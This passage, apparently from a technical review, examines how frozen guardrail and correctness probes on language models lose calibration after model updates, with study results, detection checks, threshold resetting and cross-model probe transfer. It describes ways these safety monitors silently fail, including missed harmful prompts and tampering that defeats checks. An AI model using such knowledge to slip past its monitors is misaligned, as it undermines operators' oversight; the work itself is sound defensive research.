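| −1 | 0.976 | 0.04% | 30% |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found both kinds of failure in public models. They trained a harm probe on one version of a model, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the next version. They tested 16 updates, two of them also on a second dataset, giving 18 cases. The share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The table shows five of the 18 cases.

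| Update | Benign flag rate, after ÷ before | Harmful flagged, before | Harmful flagged, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
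| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training step | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

In the worst case, shown in the table's first row, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is higher because it averages the ratios from many resamplings. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 cases, and none of the probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

The probe's failure after the update to Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 is the more dangerous one. The probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before, and the only visible sign would have been fewer flags, whereas users notice when many prompts are wrongly blocked.

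It is unclear how often an operator should expect such failures. In a first group of nine cases, mostly base models turned into chat models, the benign flag rate at least doubled in eight. In a second group of nine, mostly updates to models already tuned for chat, it doubled or halved in three. The second group is probably more like an update to a guard model, which has already been fine-tuned. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

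The training data also seems to matter. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the datasets in the RCV study. After only 25 training steps, a frozen probe at the worst-affected layer flagged 21 times the intended share of benign prompts. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the figure was 1.6 times. Each result comes from a single training run, but the difference is a concern for guard models because they are fine-tuned on safety data. Running the same weights on a different type of GPU changed the flag rate by less than 0.3%.

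### Checking and resetting the threshold

An operator can detect this failure without new labels by keeping the benign prompts used to set the threshold, running them through the updated model and counting how many the probe flags. Shire and Kim tested this check and three others on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. They called a combination damaged if the benign flag rate had doubled or halved.

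| Check | Damaged combinations detected | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Count of stored benign prompts flagged | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Flag rate estimated from the mean and spread of their scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on their scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Fall in AUROC, by Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm for almost half of the harmless updates.

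The operator can use the same stored prompts to reset the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a target benign flag rate of 1%, the new threshold is about the tenth-highest new score. In all nine cases of the first group, this brought the average benign flag rate back to within 2% of its target. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore lost detection, however. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the probe caught 62.6% of harmful WildGuardMix prompts at the new threshold, compared with 71.3% before the update.

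The stored prompts must also resemble current benign traffic, and there must be enough of them. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, then used 100 benign prompts to reset a probe's threshold for a 5% false positive rate. The probe flagged between 4% and 9% of new benign prompts. With only 100 prompts, about five determine the threshold.

The threshold still needs to be reset after realignment. When Shire and Kim applied realignment to the first group, the probes still ranked prompts well, but the benign flag rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine cases with one type of map and in six with another. Duan's 111 repairs therefore show that realignment restores the ranking, but they don't show that the old threshold works again. Shire and Kim also found that deliberate tampering can defeat these checks and repairs, so operators need to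 control who can alter the stored prompts and the model updates.

### Probes that predict errors

*Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, an anonymous submission from October 2026, studies probes that predict the errors of a vision-language model, which are the closest case to a correctness probe. According to Shire and Kim, it found that post-training mostly moves the probe's scores up or down together, so the probe still ranks errors well but its probabilities are no longer calibrated. If the shift is the same for all inputs, the operator can estimate it from unlabelled inputs and subtract it to repair the scores.

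The submission also proves that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can be calibrated for every update because, as with drift, different changes can produce the same scores. If the average estimated probability of being correct falls from 0.92 to 0.87, the update may have made the classifier less accurate or only shifted the scores.

A few labels can be enough to recalibrate an error estimator for a new model. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes an estimator that learns from the outputs of some models and then scores the answers of others. On four models absent from its training data, it had an AUROC of 0.810 but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.259. Recalibration on 100 labelled answers lowered the ECE to 0.076 with Platt calibration and to 0.058 with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve. Moving to a different model is a larger change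 than most updates, so this result is encouraging.

Platt calibration suits this problem because adjusting its two parameters, a and b, can correct for both a shift and a change of scale. In the earlier example, a total of t = 2 with a = 0.7 and b = −0.2 gave a probability of 0.77. Suppose an update changes every total t to 0.8t − 0.6, so the total in the example becomes 1.0. The old calibration now gives 0.62, but changing the parameters to a = 0.875 and b = 0.325 restores the probability to 0.77.

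Shire and Kim's data suggest that real updates require adjusting for changes in both the mean and the standard deviation of the scores. When they used both to reproduce the change in the benign flag rate, the result was within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, compared with 73.0% when they used only the mean. In the 22 cases where the rate had moved substantially, these figures were only 77% and 41%, so some updates also change the shape of the distribution.

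Fine-tuning can also change how reliable the classifier's own confidence score is, so using that score instead of a probe would not avoid the problem. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the same data in different ways. The average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the relation between confidence and output quality can change considerably from one pass through the training data to the next.

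### Carrying a probe from one model to another

A new release may have hidden states of a different size, in which case the old probe can't run at all. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each item by its position relative to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. For an item with hidden state u and an anchor with hidden state v, they compute the angle

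arccos(u·v / (|u||v|)).

With 600 anchors, every item becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the model's size. In the main version, u and v each concatenate the hidden states of all layers, so the method doesn't require matching layers between two models.

The angles between an item and its anchors can stay the same when the hidden states change. In two dimensions, for example, an item at 40° is 30° from an anchor at 10° and 50° from one at 90°. If a new model rotates all three by 25°, both angles stay the same, but a probe that used the original coordinates would give a different score.

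Their guard test used six LLMs and prompts from BeaverTails and ToxicChat. Each LLM answered the prompts, Llama-Guard-3-8B labelled the answers, and a probe learned to predict those labels from the answering LLM's hidden states. The table shows AUROCs. For transfer, Bakker and Louizos chose the probe that did best on the other labelled models, without using labels from the target model.

| Probe and target model | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
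|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, trained on the target | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| Anchored probe, trained on the target | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Anchored probe from another of the six LLMs | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| Same, applied to OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Same, applied to Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| Same, applied to GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The BeaverTails results for the last three models are imprecise because at most 4.8% of their answers were unsafe. Even so, an operator couldn't rely on a transferred probe without testing it on the new model.

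Another of their tests did concern correctness, using probes to predict from the first 128 tokens of a solution to a math problem whether the final answer would be right. Transferred probes averaged an AUROC of 0.780 within a pool of four LLMs, compared with 0.818 for anchored probes trained on the target. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probes scored about 0.52, little better than chance, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.785. A correctness probe for a guard model could fail in the same way if the new guard makes different kinds of mistakes.

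Anchored probes lost less performance than ordinary probes when the model was only updated. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 to refuse harmful requests and tested probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that look similar. Ordinary probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 AUROC points on the 3-billion-parameter model and 4.8 to 8.1 on the 7-billion-parameter model. Anchored probes lost 3.3 to 4.2 points on the smaller model and 0.1 to 1.2 on the larger one.

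The rotation argument doesn't fully explain this advantage, because the anchors' hidden states in these tests came from the original model. Recomputing them with the updated model should cancel a rotation, but it gave no consistent improvement. The ordinary probes' drop in performance also conflicts with Duan's results, in which probes for the same dataset were the most stable. How well a probe works after one fine-tune therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will work after another.

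### What RCV has to refit

Suppose an update to the classifier lowers every probe total by 1 but leaves the verdicts unchanged. A verdict that truly has a 0.70 probability of being correct now scores 0.46, so RCV flips it. RCV also flips every other verdict whose true probability of being correct is between 0.50 and 0.73. If 62 out of 100 such verdicts are correct, flipping them all corrects 38 errors and creates 62.

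The drift counters would also miscount. If the boundary were a score of 0.95, every verdict with a true probability below 0.981 would now count as a low score, which could trigger an alarm even though the traffic hadn't changed. If the update instead raised every total by 1, only verdicts with true probabilities below 0.875 would count, and RCV would flip only those below 0.27. The monitor would then be less sensitive and the correction would catch fewer errors, but no alarm would reveal either problem. In both cases, the AUROC within each verdict group would be unchanged.

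An operator who has kept the labelled items can refit the probes without new labels. Reference labels depend on the item and the policy, not on the classifier, so they remain valid as long as the policy does. The operator runs the updated classifier over the stored items and refits the probes and their calibration, as Sandoval and Topcu did after their one fine-tune. The operator should then use a separate labelled set to check the ECE in each verdict group and the adherence after flips.

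After quantization, it may be enough to run that final check with the old probes and refit them only if they fail. Duan's results suggest that quantization usually preserves the ranking, but neither Duan nor Shire and Kim report how it affects a frozen threshold.

Realignment is more useful to an operator who has deleted the labelled texts, perhaps for privacy. The operator can fit the map on any unlabelled texts, provided the old classifier is still available to process them, but would then need some new labels to recalibrate. The 100 labels in the *Pinocchio* test are a reasonable guide to how many each verdict group needs, but only if they include enough wrong verdicts.

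The drift monitor also needs new normal rates and alarm thresholds, because the old ones are based on the old probes' scores. Collecting another 2,000 live items to set them would leave a gap in monitoring, and any attack already under way would become part of the new baseline. An operator who stores recent traffic can instead take a period that an audit found free of attacks and run that traffic through the updated classifier before release.
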